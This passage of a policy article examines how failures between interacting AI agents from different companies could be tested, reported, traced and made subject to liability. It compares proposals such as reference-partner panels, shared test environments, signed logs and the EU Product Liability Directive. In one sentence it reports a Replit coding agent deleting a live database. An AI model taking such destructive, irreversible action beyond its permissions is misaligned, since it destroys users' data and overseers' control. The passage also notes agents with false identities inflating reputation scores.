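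The UK AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers and has no legal power to block a release. It also studies how people use agents. Reid and colleagues cite its work on the tools that agents can connect to through the Model Context Protocol. The share of these tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. An agent may therefore depend on other agents' work even when it never exchanges a message with them.

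The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific assessment backed by more than 30 countries, also covers the problem but doesn't impose duties on anyone. According to Reid and colleagues' summary of the report, people have fewer chances to step in when agents fail, and interactions between agents add further risks.

Australia has so far contributed analysis but no rules. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources released the work by Reid and colleagues as the first publication of the country's AI Safety Institute. The department accepts that no single organisation can fully see, control or manage these risks. Reid and colleagues identify gaps for policymakers but don't recommend laws to fill them. They refer companies to official guidance from Singapore, Australia and Australia's intelligence partners for the basics, and they list it as guidance on single agents.

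Official bodies have therefore recognised the problem, but none of these documents obliges a developer to test its agent with a competitor's.

### Ways to fill the gap

Shared responsibility can work when everyone accepts common rules. Reid and colleagues compare the problem to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems. The flight is routine because both countries follow a framework set by the International Civil Aviation Organization. No equivalent framework exists for agents yet, but several proposals would provide parts of one.

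| Proposal | Who would probably pay | What competitors would reveal | Main failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference partners | Model developers, or a public institute | Very little, if the partners are released models | Misunderstandings with unfamiliar agents |
| Shared test environment | The platform and its members | How their agents behave | Failures that appear only in a particular combination |
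| Incident reporting | Each company, plus a body to collect the reports | Failures they would prefer to keep private | Repeated failures that others could have avoided |
| Agent identity and shared logs | Platforms, with public money for the open internet | Who answers for an agent, and what it did | Failures nobody can trace, and agents with false identities |
| Liability rules | Companies found liable, and their insurers | Evidence that a court orders them to disclose | Harm to people outside the arrangement |

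Testing with reference partners is probably the easiest place to start. A panel of six would need about 3,900 dialogues for one task, and a developer could run them without a competitor's help. But developers try to stop rivals from distilling their models, and Goel reports that Anthropic introduced its strongest protections yet with Fable 5.2. Thousands of automated conversations from a competitor might look like distillation. A public institute could avoid this suspicion by running the panel itself, and it could keep some partners secret so that developers couldn't train for them.

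A shared environment, unlike a panel, can test how the grocer's and the pharmacy's actual agents divide the loading bay. Reid and colleagues point to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency as one body working on such environments. Most existing methods are designed for cases where one organiser can assemble all the agents. Companies would need a way to enter an agent without handing over its instructions, perhaps by connecting it from their own servers.

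Even in a well-run environment, the organisers have to decide where the system ends, for example whether to include the carrier's agent as well as the two shops' agents. They also have to repeat the tests, because the number of agents can change. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that passes its test with a handful of rivals and faces dozens six months later.

Incident reports could show which failures to test for. Public databases mainly record harm that has already made the news, such as when a Replit coding agent deleted a live database. Reid and colleagues argue that companies find many subtler failures internally and don't disclose them, to protect their reputations. The EU code requires developers to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, but a misread order would rarely qualify.

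In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Companies that use agents could similarly report that one model took "unit" to mean a case, without naming the customer or the product.

Reid and colleagues propose linking every agent to a responsible person or organisation and having each company sign the record of what its agents did. This would help after a failure, but a signature shows only that the company stands behind the record, not that the record is true or complete. Signing the supplier's log of the olive oil order would not have made the log more helpful.

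Companies already build identity systems when they have a commercial reason to. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks see that an agent made a purchase. Identifying who is behind an agent is harder on the open internet. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. One owner can have many agents vouch for one another, which makes reputation scores unreliable.

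The technical standards for agent identity largely exist, but no widely trusted body exists to issue the credentials. Reid and colleagues compare this with website security, where a free service called Let's Encrypt made certificates nearly universal. They think a government-funded standards body may be best placed to do the same for agents, but none has taken on the role.

Liability rules are the main proposal that would help people who never chose to deal with an agent, but they are hard to apply because harm can result from many actions that were each reasonable. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, addresses part of this problem. It treats software as a product. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they will have to consider the foreseeable effects of other products used alongside it, which could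 include another company's agent. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence.

The directive covers death, injury and damage to personal property, but not a company's lost profits. A patient injured because of a defective scheduling agent might therefore have a claim, while the retailer with 2,880 bottles of olive oil would have to rely on its contracts. Skipping a joint test to avoid a poor result that could be used in court wouldn't protect a company, because a claim under the directive doesn't require proof that the company was careless. Running the test might also reveal the defect before a patient is hurt.
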